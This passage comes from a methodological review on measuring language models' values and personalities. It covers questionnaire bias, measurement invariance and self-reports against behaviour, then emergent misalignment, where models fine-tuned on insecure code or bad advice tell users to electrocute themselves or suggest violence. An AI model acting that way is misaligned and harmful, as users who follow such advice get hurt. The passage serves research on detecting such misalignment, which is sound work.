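If a researcher reverses the scale for every item and uses only that version, the error remains but changes direction. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the scale for half the items, which would take less work than writing new ones, but nobody has tested this on their instruments.

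Balancing also has limits. A model that answers 5 to everything gets a balanced score of exactly 3, which looks like a moderate trait but provides no information about the trait. Near the ends of the scale, balancing doesn't fully cancel the bias. If a model's trait level is 4.5 and its bias rises from 0 to 1, its forward answers can only rise to 5, while its reverse answers, once reversed for scoring, fall from 4.5 to 3.5. The balanced score drops from 4.5 to 4.25 even though the trait hasn't changed.

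Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the sources of yes/no bias in ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, using 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. Huang asked the models whether they approved of an action and, separately, whether they opposed it. Some prompts put "yes" first and others put "no" first. Other prompts replaced the words with labels such as A and B, and Huang varied which label meant "yes".

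Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of −0.91, where −1 would mean always answering "no". The word contributed −0.70 and its position −0.21. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased on the ordinary yes/no questions, at −0.08, but with neutral labels it had a bias of +0.42 towards the affirmative answer, whatever that answer endorsed. Presumably a bias against the word "yes" had cancelled this out on the ordinary questions, so a model can pass a standard check for yes/no bias and still have two opposing biases.

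The size of the bias also depended on how close the decision was. Huang models the probability of endorsing an action, when the wording favours it (+) or counts against it (−), as

p± = 1 / [1 + exp(−(θ ± m)/s)]

where θ is now the model's position on the dilemma, m is the strength of the wording effect and s is how gradually the model moves from one answer to the other. With m = 0.4 and s = 0.2, a model near the balance point (θ = 0.1) would endorse the action 92% of the time under one wording and 18% under the other. With a firm position (θ = 0.9), the rates would be 99.8% and 92%. This fits Freedman and Toni's results on close decisions.

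Once Huang had balanced out these effects, the measures agreed fairly well. Stances taken from free-text decisions correlated with yes/no answers averaged over both versions of the question, and with ratings on a numerical scale. Both correlations had a median of 0.87 across model configurations, much higher than most of the correlations between formats in the earlier studies. But the dilemmas were famous ones with clear-cut sides, and all three formats asked for a decision on the same case, so the result isn't evidence that a general values questionnaire, corrected for bias, would predict advice or agentic behaviour equally well.

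### A large bias share still leaves room for stable tendencies

The 81–90% figures describe how models differ from one another, so they alone can't show whether the models lack a trait or all have it to the same degree. Developers train many models towards similar conduct, which could give them similar trait levels. Suppose the models in a panel had trait levels close to 4, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and biases with a standard deviation of 0.3. Bias would make up 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01), or 90%, of the variation between them, even though every model agreed with forward-keyed items and disagreed with reverse-keyed ones. Meyer and colleagues didn't quite observe this, since most of their models had trait estimates near the midpoint.

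The items may also be a poor fit for chatbots. A chatbot can't go to parties, so it isn't surprising if its answer to "I like to go to parties" depends on the response scale rather than the content. The study covered personality and risk but included no value surveys, and questions about honesty or fairness might draw more on what developers train into a model.

In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) found stable differences between models in a much larger set of simple judgements. Ten open-weight models rated more than 100,000 words, five times each, on 14 dimensions, such as how moral, how emotionally arousing or how masculine or feminine the word is. The researchers separated four influences on the ratings: what the models had in common, each model's overall tendency to rate high or low, its particular reactions to individual words, and noise.

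The particular reactions accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average, from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for its association with gender. Chance alone would have produced less than 0.04%. A model's unusual ratings on one dimension were also easier to predict from its own unusual ratings on the other dimensions than from other models' unusual ratings on them. It is still unknown whether these ratings of single words predict how a model advises or acts. But the tendencies they show remain after removing directional bias, and a questionnaire of a few dozen items may be too short or too badly matched to detect them.

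## Whether a questionnaire measures the same thing in a model

A balanced questionnaire cancels out a model's tendency to agree with everything, but its items may still relate to the trait differently in a model than in a person. For example, "I worry about things" separates anxious people from calm ones, but a chatbot may reject that item only because its developers trained it not to claim feelings. Before psychologists use a test to compare groups, such as speakers of two languages, they check for measurement invariance, which means that the test works the same way in each group.

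### What invariance requires

The psychologist William Meredith gave the standard definition in 1993. If X stands for a respondent's answers, θ for the level of the trait and g for the group, a test is invariant when

F(X | θ, g) = F(X | θ)

where F is the distribution of answers. Once we know someone's trait level, their group tells us nothing more about how they will answer. A French speaker and a German speaker who are equally anxious should have the same chance of giving each answer. One group can still be more anxious than the other on average.

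To test this, researchers usually assume that each answer depends on the trait in a straight line:

xᵢ = τᵢ + λᵢ θ + εᵢ

Here the trait θ is measured from the average of a reference group, so an average respondent has θ = 0. The intercept τᵢ is that respondent's expected answer to item i. The loading λᵢ is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit, and εᵢ is noise. The earlier equation for response bias is a special case in which every loading is +1 or −1 and every intercept includes the same bias.

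The level of invariance between two groups depends on which parts of this equation are the same for both. The table follows the definitions in the supplement to *Potential of large language model-powered nudges for promoting daily water and energy* (2025).

| Level | What must be equal in both groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which trait | The general structure of the answers, but no scores |
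| Metric | The loadings as well | How strongly the trait relates to other things |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average trait levels |

A still stricter level also requires equal amounts of noise. Researchers test the levels in order. They fit the model to both groups, force more of its numbers to be equal across the groups at each level, and check how much worse it fits. Two common measures of fit are the comparative fit index (CFI), which has a maximum of 1, and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which is 0 for a perfect fit. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025), which compares simulated respondents with real ones, accepts a level only if the CFI changes by no more than 0.010 and the RMSEA by no more than 0.015.

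### One model before and after training

The same definition applies to a single model, with its versions before and after training as the two groups. Suppose an item has a loading of 0.8 and an intercept of 3.0, and the model's trait level is 0.5. The expected answer is 3.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 3.4. If training raises the intercept to 3.6 but doesn't change the trait, the expected answer rises by 0.6 to 4.0. A researcher who assumed that the intercept had stayed the same would conclude that the trait had risen by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

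A change in the loading is harder to spot, because its effect depends on the model's trait level. If the loading falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the intercept stays at 3.0, the score of a model with a trait level of 1 falls from 3.8 to 3.4, while the score of a model with a trait level of −1 rises from 2.2 to 2.6. The scores move closer together even though neither model's trait level has changed.

Comparing forward-keyed and reverse-keyed averages, as in the previous section, only catches a shift that affects all items alike. Checking each item separately can also catch a shift in a single item. If the trait rises by 0.5, an item with a loading of 0.8 should rise by 0.4 and one with a loading of 0.4 should rise by 0.2. If one item rises by 0.6 and the rest don't move, that item's intercept has probably changed.

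Even this check can't determine whether the trait or the item intercepts changed in a single model. A ten-item scale gives ten before-and-after differences but has eleven unknowns: ten possible intercept changes and one change in the trait. If all ten intercepts shift in proportion to their loadings, the result looks exactly like a change in the trait. The researcher has to assume that some items kept their intercepts, or use evidence from outside the questionnaire.

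Psychologists have the same problem when they follow people over time. *Dynamic Latent Class Structural Equation Modeling* (2025) describes a questionnaire with three subscales whose loadings stayed high from the first measurement to the fifteenth, but the subscales became much more strongly correlated, as if respondents had stopped distinguishing between them. According to the tutorial, such large shifts can change what a factor means.

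Fine-tuning can also change how a model uses the answer scale. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o answered a 44-item Big Five inventory while playing 100 personas, and chose 1 or 5, the ends of the scale, in 29.8% of its answers. That share rose to 60.4% after fine-tuning on insecure code, but was 27.1% after fine-tuning on secure code. The model may have started to play its personas more extremely, or it may have stretched its answers as if every loading had gone up. Either way, researchers would need to check for this change before comparing average scores from before and after fine-tuning.

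### Big Five inventories on models

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), Sühr, Samadi and colleagues ran the first prominent test of invariance between people and language models. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 the BFI-2, a 60-item Big Five inventory. The models answered as 100 personas, each made of a few short statements such as "I love to hike", because their answers without personas varied too little to analyse.

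In people, the items group into five factors. Extraversion items, for example, load on one factor and hardly at all on the other four, and reverse-keyed items load on the same factor with the opposite sign. None of the models reproduced this pattern, though GPT-4 partly separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items.

The researchers then measured how well several versions of the human factor model fitted the answers. They counted a CFI of at least 0.95 and an RMSEA of at most 0.06 as acceptable. The table gives the results for personas that answered each item in a new conversation, along with Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency for which 0.7 is the usual minimum.

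| Respondents | Alpha | CFI, one factor per trait | CFI, three facets per trait | CFI, all five traits | RMSEA, all five traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.07 |

GPT-4's answers had a higher alpha than people's but fitted the five-trait model badly. This can happen because twelve items with an average correlation of 0.43 with each other have an alpha of 0.90 even if they correlate just as strongly with the items for another trait. A language model that rated every flattering description highly would get a high alpha on all five scales.

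The human answers don't meet the cut-offs either, and the human figures for all five traits come from a different inventory. With one factor per trait, GPT-4's fit was close to that of people. The two differed more clearly when each trait was divided into facets, such as sociability, assertiveness and energy for extraversion. This improved the fit in people from 0.79 to 0.90 but lowered it in GPT-4 from 0.74 to 0.50. With an extra factor for acquiescence, human answers reach an acceptable fit or come very close, but the calculation found no solution for any of the models.

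Sühr and colleagues conclude that the inventory is not invariant between people and these models. They did not go on to compare loadings or intercepts, because that comparison only makes sense if the factor model fits each group on its own. The personas may also have contributed to the result. Someone who loves to hike may be tidy or messy, anxious or calm, so a model playing that person has to guess most of the answers. All three models are now several generations old, and the result doesn't show whether the same is true of current ones.

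### "Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests"

Several of the same researchers later built a broader argument on these results in *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025). They compare a model's personality score to a reading from a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a zero would not mean the robot had died. *Position* calls on researchers to stop using human tests on AI systems and develop tests specific to them.

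They also object that many comparisons between models and people were almost certain to find a similarity. In one human sample, average scores on all five traits were between 2.89 and 3.66 on a five-point scale, close to the 3 that a model gets on a balanced scale by repeating one answer. A "human-like" average is therefore very weak evidence that a model has a human-like personality.

The argument also applies to comparisons between models. The knowledge benchmark MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Fine-tuning a model on legal texts could therefore raise its overall score without raising its general intelligence. A values questionnaire has the same weakness if training affects a model's answers on some topics more than others.

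The position paper's case against human tests is strongest when a score is taken to measure a human trait, and weaker when the score is used only for prediction. A score that doesn't measure the trait it is named after can still be useful if it consistently rises with the outcome being predicted.

### Whether comparisons need strict invariance

Researchers who compare countries have argued about this for years. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, summarises the dispute. The political scientist Christian Welzel and several others hold that strict invariance is too demanding a requirement, while Meuleman and colleagues argue that ignoring violations of it distorts the conclusions.

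Welzel created an index of emancipative values, which covers support for personal autonomy, choice, equality and having a voice. He argues that because answer scales have ends, answers vary little and items correlate less in a country where nearly everyone picks the top answer. An invariance test then fails for arithmetical reasons, even if people in the countries being compared understand the questions the same way. He also argues that an index is validated if its national averages relate to other things, such as democracy, as the theory predicts.

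Meuleman and colleagues reply that factor models for ordered categories can handle the ends of the scale. They add that a biased index can still correlate well with outside measures, especially if the bias is also related to those measures. Sokolov found that Welzel's own index is not invariant across countries, except for its items on reproductive and sexual choice.

Both sides have a point about models. Training often pushes answers to one end of the scale, where they have little room to move further. This may partly explain a failed test after training, but it would also make any further change in the trait hard to detect.

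A weaker standard requires only that a test rank models in the same order under different conditions. Didenko and colleagues tested 20 models with 225 scenarios in which both options were defensible. The ranking was fairly stable across topics, roles, languages and temperatures, even when scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. A stable ranking helps someone choose between models, but comparing one model before and after a change depends on stable scores.

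Stable rankings can also come from stable biases. In 141 scenarios, the option that counted towards the score could be identified with a word-based check. That option came second in 129 of them, and the main test never reversed the order, so a model that tends to pick the second option would score high in every condition. The researchers report finding no substantial order effects in a pilot, but they no longer have its details. They plan a test with both orders.

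### A questionnaire written for models

If outside evidence is the better test, as Welzel argues, a questionnaire about models should at least predict how they behave. Contreras tested this with a questionnaire written for language models, so a failure to predict behaviour can't be blamed on the use of concepts developed for humans. Its 300 items came from 12 areas in which models are known to differ, such as hedging, apologising and refusing harmless requests. One item was "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." Models rated 240 of the items, about half of which were reverse-keyed, and the other 60 were scenarios with four possible responses.

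The 25 models came from 17 developers and answered every item 30 times. Factor analysis kept 100 of the rating items, which formed five factors:

- **Responsiveness:** adapts to the user, structures its answers and engages.
- **Deference:** stays within the request and withholds judgement.
- **Guardedness:** is cautious and refuses ambiguous requests.
- **Boldness:** is original, confident and opinionated.
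- **Verbosity:** adds disclaimers, introductions and offers of more help.

Alpha was at least 0.930 for every factor. The first 15 runs and the last 15 gave nearly identical loadings. Leaving out any one developer's models barely changed the results, except that Verbosity depended heavily on OpenAI's four. But the fit was again poor, even though the items were written for language models. CFI was 0.528 for the strict factor model and 0.646 for a more flexible one. CFI tends to fall as the number of items grows, and a 30-item version reached 0.813.

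To measure behaviour, Contreras gave each model 20 ordinary requests, five times each. Three judge models rated all 2,500 replies on the five factors, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

| Factor | Self-report and people | The same, corrected for unreliability | Self-report and judge models | People and judge models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
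| Deference | −0.10 | −0.18 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.14 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | – | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The 95% confidence interval for the mean of 0.09 runs from −0.07 to 0.18, which rules out even a moderate average relationship. The estimates for single factors are far less certain, with margins of roughly 0.4 in each direction.

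### Noisy ratings and the verbosity exception

Noise could explain some of the gap, because unreliable measures limit how high a correlation can be, as in Nair and Wang's comparison of short and long answers. Contreras estimated the reliability of the human ratings by splitting each model's ratings into random halves and comparing their averages. He then divided each observed correlation by the highest correlation the reliabilities allow.

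For Verbosity, the ratings had a reliability of 0.31, while the self-reports were almost perfectly repeatable. The expected correlation between the two was therefore at most about 0.56, and the observed correlation of 0.40 is 71% of that.

Guardedness is the most convincing case of self-reports failing to match human ratings. Its human ratings were the most reliable of the five, at 0.62, and people and judge models largely agreed on which models were cautious. Yet the models that people rated as more guarded tended to describe themselves as slightly less guarded. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly above average. People rated Llama 4 Maverick as very guarded, but it described itself as a little less guarded than most.

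Verbosity may be an exception because anyone can see whether a reply contains material the user didn't ask for. Self-reported Verbosity correlated with word count at only 0.12, so it seems to reflect the impression of unrequested material more than length. The exception is uncertain because the interval for the 0.40 correlation runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and Contreras estimates that confirming it would take about 50 models. When he analysed each request separately, the average correlation was smaller, at 0.22, but statistically significant.

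The choice of requests could explain part of the gap. Only four of the 20 requests were aimed at each factor, and a cautious model has little chance to show caution when someone asks for restaurant recommendations. On the four requests aimed at Guardedness, the correlation with human ratings was 0.35. But it was −0.42 on those aimed at Responsiveness and averaged 0.01 over all five factors, so it would be a mistake to rely on the Guardedness result alone.

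Across the 12 areas, models' scores on the rating items and on the scenarios had an average correlation of −0.07, even though both are self-reports about the same habits. The gap between models' ratings and their behaviour may therefore be partly a difference between answering on a rating scale and doing any other task.

On Responsiveness, self-reports matched the judge models' ratings much better than they matched people's. Correcting for noise in the human ratings raised the correlation with people only from 0.18 to 0.26, so noise doesn't explain the gap. Controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks raised the correlation with the judges to 0.67, so those don't explain it either. The gap may exist because the judges and the tested models learned a similar idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like.

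If all three measures reflected a single underlying quality, the correlation between self-reports and people's ratings should be at least the product of the other two correlations, 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. The observed 0.18 is lower, but 25 models are too few to rule out chance. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 is significant on its own (p = 0.04) but would not be after correcting for the five factors tested. Still, researchers who checked self-reports only against judge models would have concluded that this scale was valid.

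### What counts as the sample

A loading describes how answers vary together across respondents, so it depends on who the respondents are. In studies of language models, researchers have used repeated runs of one model, many personas played by one model, or many different models as the respondents. Repeated runs show the randomness in a model's answers, and personas show how the model portrays different people. Only a sample of different models shows how models differ.

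In the position paper by Sühr and colleagues, the item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" had a loading on openness of 0.60 among 470 people and 0.25 across 100 runs of GPT-4. Openness therefore explained about 36% of the variation in the human answers and 6% in GPT-4's. Sühr and colleagues conclude that the item can't measure GPT-4's personality. But the human loading is based on differences between people, while GPT-4's is based on fluctuations within one model. If one person took the test 100 times, their loadings might not match the population's either. The analysis also had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 answered each of them the same way every time.

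Counting runs as separate respondents also makes results look more certain than they are. The usual correction is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

where n is the number of runs per item and ρ is how similar they are. Most of the models in *GYROval* answered each scenario 30 times at temperature 0, with nearly identical results. If ρ is 1, the design effect is 30, and treating the 6,750 answers from each model as independent would make standard errors about 5.5 times too small. Didenko and colleagues therefore analysed the 225 scenarios instead.

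Contreras gave each of a model's 15 runs a weight of 1/15, so every model counted once and the effective sample was 25. Repeating the analysis on one average per model gave almost the same factors, which means the factors describe differences between models and not random variation. But answers from 25 models can vary in at most 24 independent directions, however many items there are. The two sets of runs also came from the same models, so the close match between them doesn't show that the factors would appear in other models. Models from the same developer share data and training methods, which makes the effective sample smaller than 25.

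### Invariance across training stages

A formal test across training stages needs many models from both before and after post-training. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) gave a 48-item questionnaire to 206 open-weight models, including 67 pairs of a base model and its post-trained version. The questionnaire has two scales. Scale A covers claims that developers usually discourage, such as distress, loss of control and a desire for power. Scale B covers claims that suit a friendly assistant, such as warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning.

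The test rejected metric invariance between base and post-trained models. Forcing the loadings to be equal increased the misfit by 37, when about 12 would be expected by chance. Most of the difference was in scale A, where the average loading was 0.61 in base models and 0.70 in post-trained ones. Scale B's loadings were nearly the same, at 0.65 and 0.64.

Post-training raised scores on scale B in 62 of the 67 pairs, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Plisiecki and colleagues argue that these scores can be compared because scale B measures the same thing before and after post-training. Equal loadings support only part of that claim, because comparing averages also requires equal intercepts. If post-training taught models to agree with warm-sounding statements, whatever else it changed, the loadings could stay the same while every score rose.

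Qwen3.5 35B shows how hard it is to interpret such changes. Post-training lowered its score on scale A from 0.47 to 0.08. The base model endorsed the scale's claims about equally for itself and for a simulated person, but the post-trained version endorsed them far more for the simulated person. The post-trained model can evidently still produce such answers but has mostly stopped giving them about itself. The questionnaire doesn't measure whether its conduct changed too.

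The comparison also mixes the effects of training and format. The post-trained models answered in a chat, while the base models completed plain text and could only output numbers on the scale. This difference was hard to avoid because a base model tested with the chat format gave usable answers only about 5% of the time. But format alone can change a profile. When Song and colleagues, in their study of psychological questionnaires, scored four instruction-tuned models with both restricted and free answers, each model's two value profiles correlated at 0.74, 0.88, 0.98 and 0.54, respectively. Testing the post-trained models in the restricted format too would show how much of the failed invariance comes from training.

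This test concerned claims about inner experience. No published study appears to have tested a values questionnaire for invariance across training stages, or tested any questionnaire for invariance in one model before and after a specific fine-tuning. Without such a test, a change in a value score after training could come from a change in the trait, the intercepts or the loadings.

Rating a model's replies instead of asking about its values has the same problem, because the judge is then the instrument. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that an imperfect judge model can still detect a change, because its biases cancel out if they are the same before and after training. Kaplan also compares two samples from an unchanged model, which should show no difference.

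That check is good at revealing noise, but it can't reveal a bias that depends on something the training changes, since nothing has changed between the two samples. Contreras's judges, for example, rated verbosity largely by length. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. If fine-tuning changed the length or tone of a model's replies, ratings from a judge with a similar weakness could show a change in values even if the values hadn't changed. Kaplan's comparison between fine-tuning on harmful and on correct advice would expose this error if both kinds of training changed the style equally. A more direct test would be to have people rate some of the replies from before and after fine-tuning without knowing which are which.

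## Fine-tuning that makes models misbehave: probability shifts against generated answers

One way to test a measure of a model's values is to apply it to a model whose behavior has clearly changed. Jan Betley and colleagues produced such a model in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to get money quickly, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have since produced it with other narrow training data, such as bad medical or financial advice.

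When Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared. A good measure should therefore respond much less to training with this framing than to training without it. The size of the effect also depends on the questions. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the original study found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions but only 6% on a set of 48.

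### Three fine-tunes measured both ways

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on three kinds of harmful advice (medical, financial and extreme-sports). They mainly wanted to know which parts of the network cause the misbehaviour, but they measured it with both probabilities and generated answers.

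For the probabilities, they paired each prompt x with a fixed misaligned reply yᵐ and a fixed aligned reply yᵃ. If q is a reply's mean log-probability per token, the model's preference for the misaligned reply is

S = q(yᵐ | x) − q(yᵃ | x)

and the effect of fine-tuning is

ΔS = S(fine-tuned model) − S(original model)

Suppose the original model gives the misaligned reply a log-probability of −2.0 and the aligned one −1.5, so S is −0.5. If fine-tuning changes these to −1.8 and −1.6, S becomes −0.2 and ΔS is 0.3. The aligned reply still has the higher log-probability, but by a smaller margin.

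For the generated answers, they sampled eight replies at temperature 1 to each of 168 other prompts. A judge model scored each reply for alignment and coherence (whether the reply makes sense). A reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and at least 70 on coherence.

| Measure | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ΔS, 50 pairs used to locate the relevant parts of the network | 0.448 | 0.470 | 0.412 |
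| Mean ΔS, 10 validation pairs | 0.290 | 0.296 | 0.290 |
| Misaligned answers, 168 other prompts | 26.8% | 34.5% | 27.3% |

Both measures show the change. In each model, nine of the ten validation pairs shifted towards the misaligned reply. Haseeb and Tahir don't give a rate of misaligned answers for the original model, but it was probably close to zero, since Nadaf found none in 400 answers from a larger Qwen 2.5 model. A shift of 0.29 per token multiplies the odds between two 50-token replies by e¹⁴·⁵, or about two million.

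It is much less clear whether the measures agree on which model changed most, and three models are too few to establish any relationship. The rate of misaligned answers has a correlation of 0.998 with the shifts on the validation pairs, but that figure depends on one shift being 0.006 higher than the other two. The correlation with the shifts on the 50 other pairs is 0.75.

Even the differences in generated answers are uncertain. The financial model's lead over the medical one is about 4.4 standard errors if all the answers are independent, but only 1.5 if the eight answers to each prompt always agree.

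### The same nine prompts

Haseeb and Tahir also used both measures on nine further prompts. The medical, financial and sports models gave misaligned answers 38.9%, 50.7% and 41.7% of the time. Yet their average preferences S were −0.009, 0.013 and −0.022, so on average they hardly favoured either fixed reply. The financial model, which gave the most misaligned answers, preferred the misaligned reply on only three of the nine prompts.

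S covers only one wording among many, as with the prewritten replies to everyday requests, so a researcher can't infer the rate of bad answers from its sign. Comparing S with the misaligned answers prompt by prompt would be more informative than comparing them across three models, but the paper reports S for each prompt and the misaligned answers only in total.

The researchers then tried to undo the fine-tuning in a few selected attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. They replaced each head's output with what the original model would have produced. Doing this for five heads in each model lowered the rates of misaligned answers to 22.9%, 12.5% and 11.1%. In the test with fixed replies, it lowered S by 0.057, 0.120 and 0.100.

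In both tests, the drop was largest in the financial model and smallest in the medical one. But the second test replaced only the three heads that all the models had in common, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly. An earlier check used all five heads with the fixed replies and found the same order, with drops of 0.148 in the financial model, 0.110 in the third model and 0.066 in the medical one. However, it set the heads' output to zero instead of restoring the original output, and it used different prompts. Repeating the fixed-reply test with all five heads would take little compute and would allow a proper comparison.

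### What else can raise the score

All the fixed replies, aligned and misaligned, came from the medical model. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that this may favour that model. It may also favour the other two if all three learned a similar style of advice from their training data. If the misaligned replies are closer to that style than the aligned replies are, part of the shift could come from style. Using replies from an unrelated model, or from several models, would reduce this problem.

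S can also rise either because the misaligned reply becomes more likely or because the aligned one becomes less likely. In the example above, the misaligned reply became more likely by 0.2 and the aligned one less likely by 0.1. Nadaf points out that an aligned reply can lose probability for reasons unrelated to misalignment, and where possible reports the misaligned reply's contribution separately.

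Looking at the misaligned reply alone can also mislead, because fine-tuning can make a model less certain about everything. Suppose a model continues "I wish I could" with "help" 98% of the time, "travel" 1% and "control" 1%. Raising the temperature to 2 changes these to 83.2%, 8.4% and 8.4%. The worrying word, "control", becomes about eight times as likely, as does the harmless "travel". S would also rise, because the gap between "control" and "help" narrows, even though the change isn't specific to harm.

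In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) compared three versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model: the base model, the instruction-tuned model, and the instruction-tuned model after further training on insecure code. Giordani measured the probability of a fixed reply in which the model wishes it could kill dangerous people. The instruction-tuned model gave this reply a low probability, while the base model and the model trained on insecure code gave it similar, higher probabilities. Giordani concludes that the insecure code eroded earlier alignment training rather than teaching the model anything new.

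That is plausible, but the base model and the insecure-code model also spread their probability more widely over the next word after "I wish I could". Some of the rise may therefore come from this wider spread. Scoring harmless replies that are equally unlikely would show how much.

### A control that moves as well

Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on insecure code and, separately, on the educational version. Comparing the two should distinguish a harmful change from a general one. Nadaf measured the difference in log-probability between misaligned and aligned replies of matched length, and had a judge score freely generated answers.

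Training on insecure code and training on the educational version both raised the probability score on average. Insecure code was expected to produce more misaligned answers, but models trained on it gave answers judged misaligned 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on the educational version.

Both kinds of training changed the model on both measures. The educational code may not have been harmless for this model, in which case the rise in the probability score was accurate. A control needs its own check on generated answers before researchers treat it as harmless.

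Nadaf did find a difference in the probabilities at the first training step. In 69% of 75 groups of prompts, that step pushed the score towards misaligned replies more strongly with insecure code than with the educational version, though the difference was only about 7% of the push the two datasets shared. But a step on ordinary chat pointed more directly towards the misaligned replies than a step on insecure code did, and a step on insecure code whose answers no longer matched the requests pointed there more directly still.

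Nadaf relies mainly on the probability score because misaligned answers are rare in this model and the judge uses only about ten different scores. Those are good reasons to want a more sensitive measure. However, if ordinary chat data can push the probability score in the same direction, a rise doesn't show that the model has become worse.

### Judged answers also depend on the method

The rate of misaligned generated answers, against which the probabilities are compared, depends on how the answers are scored. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers several times. The share of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge model and whether a score exactly at the threshold counted as misaligned.

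Changes in misalignment rates from before to after fine-tuning depend less on the threshold for misalignment than the rates themselves do. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) varied this threshold from 50 to 90. The rates changed, but the pattern before and after fine-tuning stayed the same in four models and three tasks.

Incoherent answers are another difficulty. Haseeb and Tahir calculated the misalignment rates as a share of all answers, but about a fifth to a quarter of the answers to the nine prompts fell below the coherence threshold. Counting only coherent answers would raise the three rates from 38.9%, 50.7% and 41.7% to about 51%, 62% and 53%. A probability score has no coherence filter. A model that now writes nonsense still assigns a probability to both fixed replies, so the score can shift even when the model has mostly just become incoherent.

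### A benchmark with four modes

Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark, EMERGE, that could support a much larger comparison. Its software can test a model in four ways:

- **Free-form:** The model writes an answer, and judge models score it.
- **Lettered choice:** The model sees an aligned and a misaligned reply as options, and the software compares the probabilities of their letters.
- **Sequence:** The software compares the mean log-probabilities of the two full replies, much as Haseeb and Tahir did.
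- **Pivotal token:** The model receives the start of a reply that is about to turn one way or the other, and the software compares the probabilities of the first token of each ending.

The pivotal-token mode avoids most problems with length and style, because the text is identical up to the point of measurement. But the model might never have written that text itself.

The paper reports only free-form results. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 harmful datasets, which gave 104 fine-tuned models, and tested them on up to 3,202 prompts covering eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. They left out prompts on the subject of the training data. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after it, the shift is

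Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

which is 0 for no change and 1 if the model now always misbehaves. The average shift was 0.233. For control models, which mostly trained on the same prompts with good answers, it was −0.023. So these free-form scores do separate harmful from harmless training.

Only one control clearly failed. Ministral 3 14B had a shift of 0.275 after training on secure code, while no other control exceeded 0.090. The prompts for that secure code mostly differed from those for the insecure code, which supports using the same prompts for both.

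With 104 fine-tuned models, a correlation between two measures would have to reach about 0.19 to be statistically significant, compared with 0.997 with three models. The threshold would be somewhat higher in practice because many of the 104 share an original model or a dataset.

EMERGE also indicates how much agreement to expect. The researchers put Betley and colleagues' eight questions to the same fine-tuned models and used the same judges. The rate of misaligned answers correlated at 0.84 with the average shift over the eight behaviours. But among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. A probability score that correlated at 0.84 with the average shift would therefore do as well as a second set of free-form questions, but it would still reveal little about which behaviours had changed.

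### How much harmless training changes the answers

A harmless control is most useful when the changes are small. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict from a dataset whether training on it would make a model misbehave, so they needed a rule for when misbehaviour had increased. For each of 16 kinds of misbehaviour, they wrote 200 multiple-choice questions with one misaligned option each, and sampled 20 answers per question.

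With 200 questions, a rise of only half a percentage point can be statistically significant. Chen and colleagues therefore also required the average rise to exceed a floor:

floor = μ + Kσ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the model's change after six harmless fine-tunes on factual questions about subjects such as astronomy and music theory. The researchers chose K separately for each model so that harmless training would cross the floor no more than 5% of the time. For example, if μ is 0.3 percentage points, σ is 0.2 and K is 3, the floor is 0.9 points. A rise of 0.6 points would not count, even if it were significant, because it is below the floor.

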